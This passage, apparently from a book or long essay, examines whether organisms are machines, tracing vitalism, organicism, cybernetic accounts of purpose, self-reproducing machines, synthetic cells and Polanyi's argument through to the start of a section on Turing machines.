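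Nicholson writes that the empirical evidence was mostly on Driesch's side. This is true of his dispute with Roux, but none of the evidence favoured an entelechy over an undiscovered physical mechanism.

### Loeb's chemical machines

The physiologist Jacques Loeb drew the opposite conclusion from work on the same animal. In 1899 he got unfertilised sea urchin eggs to develop into larvae by temporarily changing the salts in their seawater. In *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* (1912), he predicted that physics and chemistry would eventually explain development, regeneration and fertilisation in full.

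His experiment did not explain how an egg develops into a larva once it has been started, so in 1912 he could answer Driesch's claim of impossibility with little more than a research programme. The programme has held up much better than the claim, because embryonic cells signal to each other with molecules that biologists can isolate and alter.

Loeb called organisms chemical machines, while acknowledging that manufactured machines did not yet develop, preserve or reproduce themselves. His use of "machine" is therefore broad enough to include the abilities that Kant said a watch lacks. One can accept Loeb's prediction about chemistry and still deny that an organism is the same kind of thing as a watch.

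### Organicism

J. S. Haldane, a British physiologist who studied breathing, rejected both the vital force and the machine as explanations of life. In 1917 he adopted the name organicism for his position. Organicists hold that living things contain no special force or substance, but that the organisation of the whole affects what the parts are and do in a way that has no equivalent in a machine. Haldane objected that the vital force did not match the observed facts and gave experimenters nothing to work with. Nicholson nevertheless calls organicism "naturalized vitalism", because he counts the belief that life is irreducible as vitalist. The label is misleading because it groups Haldane with Driesch, who did believe in an extra agent.

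Haldane's argument against viewing organisms as machines starts from the steady composition of the blood. Physiologists explained it by the structure of organs such as the kidneys and lungs. But the material of those organs is constantly replaced, and they depend on the blood to stay in working order. Haldane concluded that explaining the blood by the organs was circular.

The circularity disappears once we consider time, because today's kidneys keep the blood in the condition that tomorrow's kidneys will need. This doesn't explain how the arrangement arose, which most biologists attribute to natural selection. Still, Haldane had identified a real difference between organisms and ordinary machines, since the pump in an air conditioner is not rebuilt out of the coolant it circulates. He was less convincing when he wrote that mechanistic physiology had no coherent account of how organisms resist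 disturbance and recover from it, because a thermostat also resists disturbance.

The embryologist Joseph Needham, himself an organicist, complained that Haldane had left organisation unexplained and so had come close to vitalism again. The biologist J. H. Woodger agreed that the concept needed work, and in 1929 he called it "something of a scandal" that biologists had not taken organisation seriously.

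The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy gave the idea some physical content by describing organisms as open systems, which stay in a steady state only while matter and energy flow through them. In *Reconceptualizing the Organism*, Nicholson (2018) uses this to explain why a machine survives being switched off and an organism does not. Only the organism needs a constant supply of energy to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings. But he also counts whirlpools and flames as open systems, so openness alone cannot explain what distinguishes organisms.

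Newts provided the organicists with one of their best examples. In the 1940s the Swiss embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newt embryos with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Cells with more sets are larger, but the embryos had correspondingly fewer of them, and both the animals and their organs were of normal size. Nicholson, who takes the case from a 2000 article by Marc Kirschner, John Gerhart and Tim Mitchison, gives figures for a duct in the embryonic kidney:

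| Chromosome sets | Cells around the duct in cross-section |
|---|---|
| One | 5 to 8 |
| Two (normal) | 3 to 5 |
| Five | 1 to 3 |

The duct had the same width and the same wall thickness in all three, even where a single large cell had to bend all the way round it.

The experiment does not establish Nicholson's conclusion that an organism cannot be reduced to the properties and interactions of its parts. It rules out that the embryo builds a duct by assembling a set number of cells of a set size. But cells could produce the right width by interacting, if they responded to something that depends on distance and not on the number of cells, such as the concentration of a chemical spreading through the tissue. Similarly, a bricklayer can build a wall to the same height with large or small bricks by measuring as he goes. The newt's duct has no separate builder, so its cells and the tissue around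 them must regulate its width.

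## Feedback machines and the claim that they have purposes

A newt's kidney duct keeps its normal width without anyone measuring it. Engineers had long known how to build things that also regulate themselves. In the third century BC Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, needed a constant flow of water for a clock. He used a float that sank with the water and opened a valve, and the incoming water lifted the float until the valve closed. *The Engineering of Purpose* compares this to the tank of a flush toilet. In 1788 James Watt gave the steam engine a pair of spinning metal balls that swung outwards when the engine ran too fast, which reduced its supply of steam.

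In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow claimed that some self-correcting machines have purposes in the same sense as animals. The seven-page paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

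### What counts as a purpose

Rosenblueth and his colleagues proposed to study objects only by their inputs and outputs. They defined "behaviour" as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, and used a series of questions to divide it into kinds.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active: a torpedo under its own power | Passive: a thrown stone |
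| Is the active behaviour directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a torpedo homing on a ship | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Teleological: an amoeba following a stimulus | Non-teleological: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive: the amoeba again |

In their definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object "reaches a definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought voluntary action makes the concept of purpose unavoidable. Someone who lifts a glass of water decides to drink without deciding which muscles will contract or in what order.

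In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move toward a final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can just as easily fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo differs from both because reaching the target is part of how it works. If the ship turns, its noise reaches the torpedo from a new direction, and the difference between that direction and the torpedo's heading moves the rudder.

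Rosenblueth and colleagues called machines such as the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that seeking a target is part of how the torpedo operates, which is not true of a gun. The phrase is easy to misread because in the older sense of the words the torpedo's purposiveness is extrinsic. A navy chose the target and benefits from the hit, while the torpedo is destroyed and gains nothing.

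The paper is also inconsistent about feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" for both a signal from the goal that starts the movement and the later signals that correct it.

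### A thermostat in numbers

Suppose a unit that can both heat and cool a room checks the temperature every ten minutes. Call the present temperature T and the setting on the dial S. Then

next T = T + k(S − T) − d

where S − T is the gap, k is how strongly the unit responds to the gap, and d is the number of degrees that a disturbance removes in ten minutes. (Background heating already replaces what leaks through the walls.)

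With the dial at 20 degrees and k at 0.5, each correction closes half the gap between the room's temperature and the setting. If the room starts at 12 degrees, the gap is 8, so the unit adds 4 degrees and the room reaches 16. The readings run 12, 16, 18, 19, 19.5. If the room starts at 28, the unit cools it instead, and the readings run 28, 24, 22, 21.

Once the room has reached 20, someone opens a window that lets out 1 degree every ten minutes. The temperature drops to 19, then 18.5, then 18.25, and settles at 18, where the gap of 2 produces a correction of 1 degree, matching the loss. With a heater on a timer and no thermometer, the room would have kept losing a degree every ten minutes. With feedback, the leftover gap is d divided by k, so a stronger response shrinks it, and engineers can remove it by letting the correction build up for as long as any gap remains.

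A response can also be too strong. With the window shut, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k. If k is 1.5, the unit overshoots, but the gap still shrinks toward zero, going from 8 to −4, then 2, then −1. If k is 2.5, the gap goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27, and the room alternates between too hot and too cold by growing amounts.

Nahas writes that Wiener and Bigelow knew this fault from machines, and that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patient overshoots in the same way. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which doctors associate with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but it swings more and more as a glass of water nears the mouth, until the water spills. Drawing on this comparison with machines, the 1943 paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement, a claim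 that physiologists could test.

The calculation also removes the old worry that a purpose requires a future state to cause a present one. The current gap between the room's temperature and the target switches the heating on, not the warm room an hour from now. The target is there from the start as the position of a dial. This setting has the same role as the thought of the rent in Kant's example of the house owner, but it requires no mind. Rosenblueth and his colleagues wanted to separate purpose from questions about causes, but they did not need to, because ordinary causes are enough.

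### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat with its wires crossed heats a warm room and cools a cold one. In the equation, k is now negative, so each step widens the gap, and the device has no way to correct this. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could correct this kind of fault in itself.

Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side, and the position of each magnet affected the others. With some settings of the connections, the magnets returned to the centre after a push. With others, they moved further and further away from it. Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. Four such switches have 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, or 390,625, combinations, according to the website Strix Research, which retells Ashby's book chapter by chapter.

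In Ashby's machine, a switch moved only when a magnet swung past a critical limit. The switch then stepped to its next position, which changed the connections, and it kept stepping until the magnets stayed within their limits. An experimenter could reverse a connection by hand, and the machine would become unstable, go through new settings and become stable again. Ashby had not determined in advance which settings would make it stable. He called a system of this sort ultrastable, because it corrects its errors and also changes how it corrects them when the old way fails.

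Ashby thought that nervous systems adapt by the same means. According to Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, he first offered ultrastability as a plausible explanation and later argued that it was a necessary one. His four magnets show only that a blind search is sufficient to restore stability in a small machine, not that it is necessary. Blind search also slows rapidly as units are added. If each unit has an even chance of landing on a good position, and all must be right at once, the average number of tries is 16 for four units and over a million for twenty. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, put the design into a simulated robot and found that adding units increased the time needed.

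Unlike Kant's watch, the homeostat could recover from some faults by rearranging its own connections, though it could not replace a burnt-out coil. At a conference in 1952, Ashby described the organism as a mechanism whose basic task is to keep itself alive. He used the dials on a ship as an analogy for the quantities an organism must hold steady. Nahas objects that the dials have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. The objection is too strong for a ship, since a captain who ignores the boiler pressure may lose it, but it does apply to the homeostat. Ashby set the machine's limits himself, and it would have lasted just as long with its magnets jammed to one side. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* rightly claims only that one may interpret the critical values as a goal.

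### Stopped clocks and missing pins

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the 1943 definitions would cover almost anything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a motionless object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it, since it changes in relation to its surroundings. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". Nahas reports two of his counterexamples. Under the definitions, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January acquires a purpose, because it has reached a final condition correlated with an event. A roulette wheel acquires one when someone adds a weight to it.

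In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to practically everything they had written. They conceded that a weighted roulette wheel and a compass needle are purposeful in a passive way. But they still insisted that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the nature of the thing that acts. They asked readers to picture a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls were driving instead of a person.

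Whether a person or automatic controls steer the car makes little difference to an analysis of the steering, because either has to register where the man is and turn the wheel towards him. A court would still want to know whether anyone at the wheel meant to kill him and, if nobody was there, who had installed the controls. Their reply also doesn't deal with the stopped clock, which reached its final condition by luck.

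Taylor's other difficulty is about goals whose object does not exist. The 1943 definition makes a goal a relation to another object or event, so that object or event has to exist. Nahas recounts a case, awkward for this definition, that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already described in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and can hunt just as well when there is none to find. Perry suggested that finding a pin would complete the search as a key fits a lock, whether or not anyone has made the key.

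Rosenblueth and Wiener's rule about recognising purpose from the act offers a similar way out. An observer can ask what would end the search. A heat-seeking missile in an empty sky has no target, but an observer can discover its goal by seeing which objects it would turn towards. This works well enough, but it replaces the original definition, since the goal is now a condition that would end the behaviour rather than a relation to something that exists.

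The control theorist William Powers put the target inside the system. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he complained that psychologists had failed to describe control from the behaving system's point of view. From that point of view, a thermostat controls the reading of its own sensor, and controls the room's temperature only through that reading. Wrapping a warm hand around the sensor turns the heating off even in a cold room. The target is the setting that the device compares with the reading, and this setting can exist even if nothing outside the device ever matches it.

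### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

Asking what a system would have done had things gone differently makes it easier to exclude accidents like the stopped clock. Gerd Sommerhoff based a definition on this idea in *Analytical Biology* (1950). An anti-aircraft gun is directed at its target if it would have swung left had the aircraft turned left, and would likewise have followed the aircraft along a range of other possible flight paths. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in lectures published in 1977, discussed two marks of goal-directed behaviour: persistence despite disturbances, and plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal by different routes or from different starting points.

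The clock has neither mark. If its spring had been a little stronger, it would have stopped on 3 January, and nothing in it would have moved the breakdown back to midnight. Both marks come in degrees, because a system may cope with a wide or narrow range of disturbances. Researchers have since tried to measure such degrees in AI systems.

A marble in a bowl also has both marks. It returns to the bottom after a push, and it ends up there from any point on the rim. If the bowl is full of syrup, the marble creeps back without overshooting, and the thermostat's equation describes its motion near the bottom. Over equal intervals of time, it covers the same fraction of the remaining distance.

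One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Glanville, in *A Ship without a Rudder*, argues that we must assume an internal goal in every stable system, and that whether something counts as a goal depends on the observer. More examples like the marble can't refute this view. But on such a view, when we learn that a thing has a goal, we learn only that it is stable, which we already knew.

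Nagel instead added the condition that the variable a disturbance changes and the variable that corrects for it must be able to vary independently. A thermostat system meets this condition, because with the sensor disconnected the heater can run at full power in a hot room. A marble in a bowl does not, because its distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back, and neither can change without the other unless the bowl or gravity changes.

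If we leave the thermostat's wiring alone, the temperature fixes the heater's output just as strictly. But the wiring is a separate part, and someone can cut it or give it a false signal while the room and the heater stay as they were. Nobody can give a marble a false signal, though chemists can give one to a bacterium, using compounds that bind to its receptors but that it cannot use as food.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had another way of excluding the marble in 1943, when they held that only active behaviour could be purposeful. The marble is passive because it rolls back on the energy from the push, whereas a heater burns fuel. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this requirement in 1950 when they counted the compass needle as purposeful, which meant that the marble counted too.

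The energy condition is worth restoring, together with Nagel's. A candle flame supplies its own energy, but it has no separate part that registers a draught and directs the correction. The thermostat, the torpedo and the bacterium meet both conditions, while the flame, the marble and the stopped clock each fail at least one. Together the conditions make a workable definition of goal-directed behaviour, but it still puts a torpedo and the sailor who launched it in the same class.

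### Whose target it is

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. In one of the arguments that Nahas sets out, a helmsman steers a ship, and we attribute the purpose to him rather than to the man and ship as a single thing. If an automatic pilot takes over, the cybernetic account has to attribute the purpose to the sensor, the steering gear and the connection between them as a whole. Jonas thought that the same account would then have to attribute the helmsman's purpose to the whole crewed ship, which is plainly wrong. This argument is not decisive, because the helmsman's own steering depends on his eyes, nerves and hands working together, and nobody doubts that he has purposes because of that.

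Jonas also considers a pilot who merely follows orders. A feedback description fits the pilot quite well, but it leaves the commander's purpose unexplained. If the commander is following orders too, the same question arises about whoever gave them, and so on up to someone whose concerns are their own. For Jonas, the chain ends in living things, which must maintain their metabolism to exist. The regress shows that purposes passed down from elsewhere must have begun somewhere, but a further argument is needed to show that they can begin only in organisms.

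Failure is a harder problem for the claim that feedback machines have purposes. A patient with purpose tremor who spills his water has failed, because he wanted to drink it. A cybernetician can say that a torpedo also fails when it swings about and misses, since the gap between its heading and the target has measurably grown. But the torpedo is no worse off for missing, whereas the patient is still thirsty. The feedback equation has a term for how far a system is from its target, but none for whether missing leaves the system worse off.

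Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher trained in medicine, thought the comparison between organisms and machines ran in the wrong direction. In *Machine and Organism*, he observes that people have nearly always explained the organism by the machine and hardly ever the reverse. For a long time machines ran on human or animal muscle, so explaining bodies by them would have been circular. The comparison became possible with devices such as the catapult and the spring-driven automaton, which store energy and release it later. The delay makes it easy to forget that a living body supplied the energy.

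Canguilhem concluded that machines, even self-regulating ones, are organs of the human species, as a pulley extends the arm. According to Nahas, he even thought that a machine has more purpose than an organism, in the sense that people build it for one job, which it does rigidly. A thermostat, for example, does not change its own setting. In an organism, one organ may take over another's work, and a sick person may settle into a new way of living, as when someone with a tremor learns to drink through a straw.

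The homeostat is less rigid than Canguilhem's machines because it finds new connections when the old ones fail, but it cannot change its own limits. An engineer could add a second controller to lower the thermostat's target at night, but that controller would need a target too. Canguilhem's history is weaker evidence about what machines could become. Machines have so far served people's purposes because people built them. But being produced by people does not make something their organ, since children are also produced by people and nobody considers them organs of their parents.

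Powers rightly objected that psychologists had dismissed control theory as a "mere machine analogy". Feedback explains how a target steers behaviour, as literally for a hand reaching for a glass as for a heated room. But the equation includes the target without showing where it came from. *The Things We Do* describes a driver who sets the cruise control at 65 miles per hour, a speed that "somehow becomes the system's goal or purpose". The driver chose that speed and is the one who wants to get somewhere. In a fever, the brain's target for body temperature may rise to 39 degrees, and a patient at 38 shivers for the same reason that a heater comes on in a cold room. Nobody outside the patient set that target, and the patient benefits if the fever helps to fight the infection.

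## Machines that build machines

In 1790 Kant wrote that one watch does not produce other watches, and no machine at the time could produce others like itself. In lectures from 1948 onwards, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine need not be more complex than the machine it builds. Self-reproducing machines had seemed impossible because a machine tool seemed to need both its product's whole plan and the equipment for carrying it out. That would make it more complex than its product, and each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

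### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by a supply of loose parts. It has a constructor, which can read a description of any machine and build that machine. It also has a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it, and a controller, which operates the other two. Lastly, it carries a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. It reproduces as follows:

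1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine and releases it.

The new machine now has everything the old one had, so it can reproduce in turn.

The tape does not describe itself, which avoids an infinite regress. Suppose the machine has 1,000 parts and the tape needs ten symbols to describe each, or 10,000 symbols in all. If the constructor had to build the new tape as well, the old tape would need another 100,000 symbols to describe those 10,000, another million to describe the 100,000, and so on, so no finite tape could be complete. Instead, the constructor first uses the 10,000 symbols as instructions, and the copier then duplicates them directly, so it needs no description of the tape.

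The design also removes the worry about declining complexity, because the constructor builds whatever the tape describes, including a machine with more parts than it has itself. If the copier makes a mistake, the next machine will be built differently and, if it still works, will pass the change on to its descendants.

After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists discovered that cells use it in both of these ways. To make a protein, a cell transcribes a gene into RNA, and a ribosome reads the RNA three bases at a time and links the matching amino acids. Before the cell divides, enzymes copy the DNA base by base, whether or not a given stretch has a function. The parallel with von Neumann's machine is inexact because DNA does not specify every part of a cell. New membrane, for instance, grows from old membrane. But the cell and the machine both need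 a working reader to use their instructions, and in both, the instructions include how to make another reader. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) follows the physicist Howard Pattee in calling this "semantic closure", meaning that the symbols help to construct the mechanisms that interpret them.

Von Neumann worked out his design in detail for a simulated world, a grid of squares that each have one of 29 states and change according to the states of their neighbours. He died before finishing it, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed and published it in 1966. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento published a working computer implementation, which used a few extra states. Christopher Langton made a much smaller replicator in 1984, a loop of squares around which the instructions circulate. It cannot build arbitrary machines, but like von Neumann's design, it uses its instructions twice,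 once to extend an arm that curls into a new loop and once to fill that loop with a copy. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that von Neumann and Langton engineered their replicators by hand.

Von Neumann's machine meets only the first two requirements on Kant's list: its parts produce other parts, and it produces others of its kind. If someone changes a square in the constructor, the machine neither detects nor corrects the fault, and will probably jam. A thermostat is therefore goal-directed by the behavioural definition and von Neumann's machine is not, although only von Neumann's machine can reproduce. A critic who says that machines lack goals because they do not produce themselves has to explain why self-reproduction would give goals to a machine that cannot correct anything.

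### Replicators that nobody wrote

Von Neumann's machine still has a designer, which Kant had ruled out for a natural purpose. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a designer. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, such as "move one place to the left" or "copy this byte over there", and most of the others do nothing.

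In each round the programs pair off at random. The computer joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program for a limited number of steps, and then cuts it in half. While running, a program can overwrite its own bytes and its partner's. Nothing in the set-up rewards copying, yet in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs had taken over the memory within 16,000 rounds. One of them was a short loop that copied a byte into its partner on each pass. It wrote itself backwards, but the copy still worked because the program read the same in both directions.

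Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite one another, not because of lucky starting bytes or random mutation. Replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs stopped after 128 rounds, and takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off as with it on. But the researchers could detect a replicator only after it had spread, by checking how far the memory's contents would compress, since a memory full of copies compresses very well. Even when they planted a working replicator at the start, it took over in only 22 per cent of the short runs, so other replicators could easily have appeared and died out unnoticed.

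A follow-up involving two of the same researchers corrects the conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for individual replicators. It pairs a program with random noise, pairs the resulting copy with fresh noise, and continues for five generations to test whether most of the bytes survive. The researchers then counted the average number of programs they had to examine before finding the first replicator.

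| Source of the programs | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| Programs that run in pairs and rewrite one another | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful value added to the commands | 94,000 |

A random search with a suitable mix of bytes therefore finds replicators much faster than interaction does. (The paper puts the last gain at about 25 times, but its figures give more than 50.) However, the researchers chose that mix knowing which bytes were commands. When they mutated one byte in a hundred per round and gave every value an equal chance, they needed 440 million programs to find a replicator, far more than with interaction. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread, because a program can overwrite another only if the two run together.

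The programming language, which serves as the physics of these worlds, also affects how easily replicators arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single command can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself in billions of executions.

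Nobody wrote the self-replicating programs that did arise, but people wrote the interpreter, the software that carries out each command. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in von Neumann's grid, the constructor is encoded in the replicator itself. The programs that arose only copy their own text, and they depend on an interpreter that they neither describe nor build. Organisms don't make the laws of chemistry either, so the fact that people supplied the programs' physics is not enough reason to dismiss them. But a cell does make the ribosomes that read its genes, and the programs make nothing comparable.

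In Kant's examples, reproduction always went together with parts that maintain one another. These experiments separate the two. The programs produce their own kind, as von Neumann's machine does, and unlike his machine they have no designer, but their parts do not maintain one another. If a stray byte breaks a program's copying loop, the program stays broken until another one overwrites it.

### Robots that take in parts

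Replacing damaged parts is harder in the physical world, where parts have weight and a robot has to find them. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from motorised bars with a magnet at each end. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can extend to 43, and by itself can only crawl forwards and backwards.

Six bars started out separate. Three joined into a triangle and three into a star, and the triangle then absorbed the star. The combined shape crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope. In another test, a tetrahedron latched on to a fresh bar, dropped its "dead" walking stick, toppled twice to get into position and picked up the replacement.

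Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as growth by the robot's own abilities, with nothing supplied from outside except energy and robot parts. Human operators steered the robotic bars by keyboard throughout, but this doesn't count as outside help under that definition. The operators had to learn to steer them, and the researchers adjusted the ledge, obstacle and carpet over 37 attempts at folding a tetrahedron. After the last adjustment, they succeeded on the sixth try. None of 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs, in which the bars moved at random, produced a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues argue that longer runs would eventually produce one, so that the bars could "grow" unaided. Even if they are right, growth that depends on chance collisions falls well short of a body directing its own growth.

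By Kant's standard, the robot accumulates parts rather than grows, because the bars it adds are already finished. Each has its own motors and charged batteries and costs more than $200 in materials. No bar can make another bar, or even a magnet. The robot resembles an organism more in replacing lost parts than in growing.

### Building a cell from a list of ingredients

Biologists have also tried to assemble a cell from parts that are not alive. In July 2026 Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a fatty sac filled with DNA, proteins and other molecules. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reports that it grows, copies its DNA and divides. Other groups had achieved each of these separately. Adamala's group announced the result before the manuscript had passed peer review.

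SpudCell's genome has about 90,000 base pairs, split among seven rings of DNA. Calles, chief engineer at the synthetic-cell company b.next, writes in *SpudCell, what is that?* that the genome encodes the enzyme that copies the DNA and 31 of the 36 proteins in a standard kit for turning genes into proteins. To feed, the cell makes a membrane protein that binds to smaller sacs, which fuse with the cell and release their contents. To divide, it makes another membrane protein, to which bulky molecules attach. As these molecules crowd together, they bend the membrane until a daughter cell pinches off.

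SpudCell cannot make ribosomes, the small RNAs that bring them amino acids, the lipids in its membrane or the molecules that supply its energy, so the researchers have to provide them, many in the feeder sacs. They also provide the bulky molecules that force division, and in many experiments they divided the cells by pushing them through a filter. Hunt (2026) reports in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch for the first time* that a generation takes about 12 hours, against 30 minutes for *E. coli*, and that the cells last for about five generations. By then only about 30 per cent of them have all seven rings of DNA, because nothing in the cell sorts the rings between its daughter cells.

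Calles fairly concludes that SpudCell grows but does not reproduce, since it doesn't produce itself anew. In von Neumann's terms, the cell makes its own copier but only some of its constructor. It does not make the ribosomes, which read the genetic instructions and are exceptionally hard to make. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* quotes the biophysicist Jamie Williamson as saying that about a third of a bacterium's ribosomes are occupied with making parts for other ribosomes. Adamala herself says that her creations are cells but are not alive.

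There is some evidence of selection. The group mixed in cells with a variant gene that made more of the feeding protein. These cells rose to about 60 per cent of the population after five generations, and to 70 per cent when food was scarce. But the researchers had introduced the variant themselves, and the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA is so accurate that it hardly ever creates a useful mutation.

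Other groups have made some of the parts SpudCell lacks. In *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro*, Yamagishi, Sonoyama and colleagues (2026) describe a ring of DNA, 53,000 base pairs long, that encodes all 26 proteins of the system that copies it. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and membrane biosynthesis* describes sacs that copy a genome encoding six proteins and also make membrane components, whereas SpudCell has to get its lipids from food. These results make it more likely that the gaps in SpudCell are engineering problems, though nobody has built a working ribosome from scratch.

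### Kant's list, item by item

| Kant's item | Von Neumann's machine | Self-copying programs | Bar robots | SpudCell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts produce other parts | Yes | Yes, using the interpreter's copy command | No | Some proteins and DNA, no ribosomes |
| Produces others of its kind from outside material | Yes | Yes, by overwriting a neighbour | Only by helping to assemble finished bars | For a few generations, with help |
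| Replaces lost parts | No | No | Yes, with an operator | Some proteins, but not a lost ring of DNA |
| Makes good an original defect | No | No | No | No |
| Repairs itself when it goes wrong | No | No | Sometimes rejoins after a fall, with an operator | No |
| Supplied from outside | The grid and its rules, the first machine | Interpreter, memory, running time | Bars, charged batteries, terrain, steering | Ribosomes, lipids, energy-rich molecules, handling |

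The simulated machines reproduce but do not repair themselves, while the robots can do some repair but cannot make their own parts. Reproduction is easier than repair in a simulated world, where material is always available and nothing wears out.

The last row needs care because organisms also take a lot from outside. Kant allowed for this when he wrote of organising outside material, and a tree is no less self-producing because it needs sunlight. Needing complex supplies does not always disqualify a system either. People need vitamins that they cannot make, and a virus uses its host's ribosomes, although for that reason many biologists deny that viruses are alive. The important difference is in how much of the work of making its own parts a system does, which is a matter of degree. SpudCell does much more of this work than the robots and much less than any bacterium. None of the four cases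 suggests a limit to how much of it a machine could do.

### Polanyi on design and physical law

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, offered a different reason for thinking that life is more than physics. *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) begins with machines. A watch obeys the laws of physics, but the same brass also obeys them when melted down, so the laws cannot be what makes it a watch. They allow many arrangements of the brass, and the watchmaker chooses one. Polanyi called such an arrangement a boundary condition. A machine works because its design harnesses physical processes, and someone who knew only the position and motion of every atom in it would still not know what it was for.

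Polanyi then extended the argument to DNA. DNA can store instructions because chemistry does not determine the order of its bases. If it did, every strand would have the same sequence and could carry no information, just as a page could carry no message if the chemistry of ink determined the order of the letters. He concluded that neither machines nor organisms can be reduced to physics and chemistry.

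Polanyi's argument about reduction cannot separate organisms from machines, because it applies to both for the same reason. Polanyi said this himself and compared organisms to machines in this respect. Anyone who quotes him to show that an organism is not a machine needs a further argument that he did not supply.

Polanyi's conclusion is also easy to read too strongly. Physical laws alone never determine a particular arrangement. A pebble's shape, for example, also depends on the rock it broke from and the river that wore it down. Polanyi could answer that a gene's sequence, unlike a pebble's shape, has a function. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that anything besides physical processes produced the sequence. In the experiments with random programs, the interpreter's rules permit any string of bytes and so don't dictate a replicator, yet replicators arose under those rules without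 anyone choosing their sequences.

A critic can still object that an engineer sets a watch's boundary conditions while a cell sets its own, but this is Kant's point about production and does not depend on the gap between law and design. Von Neumann's machine already weakens the contrast, since another machine builds each one after the first. Polanyi's account of design fits computers particularly well, because the physics of the circuits does not determine which program they run.

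## The computer as a model of the mind and brain

Descartes argued that no machine could match human competence, assuming that every kind of action needs its own mechanism. That assumption is false for the machine the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, which can take on a new task without a new mechanism.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads the symbol in one square at a time, and a table of rules. It is always in one of a finite number of states. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Different tables make machines that do different things, such as adding or sorting names. A table is itself a list of symbols, so it can be written on the tape. Turing worked out the rules for a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its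 tape and does what that machine would have done.

Descartes called reason a "universal instrument", and Turing's machine is a universal instrument for calculation. Its universality doesn't imply that a program exists for every human ability. Computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, is a further claim about minds. Some critics have tried to refute it with Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof.

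### One sum on different hardware

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts connected Turing's mathematics to the brain. They simplified the nerve cell to a unit that either fires or does not. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired a moment earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. They showed that networks of such units can carry out any operation of elementary logic, and arithmetic can be built from those operations.

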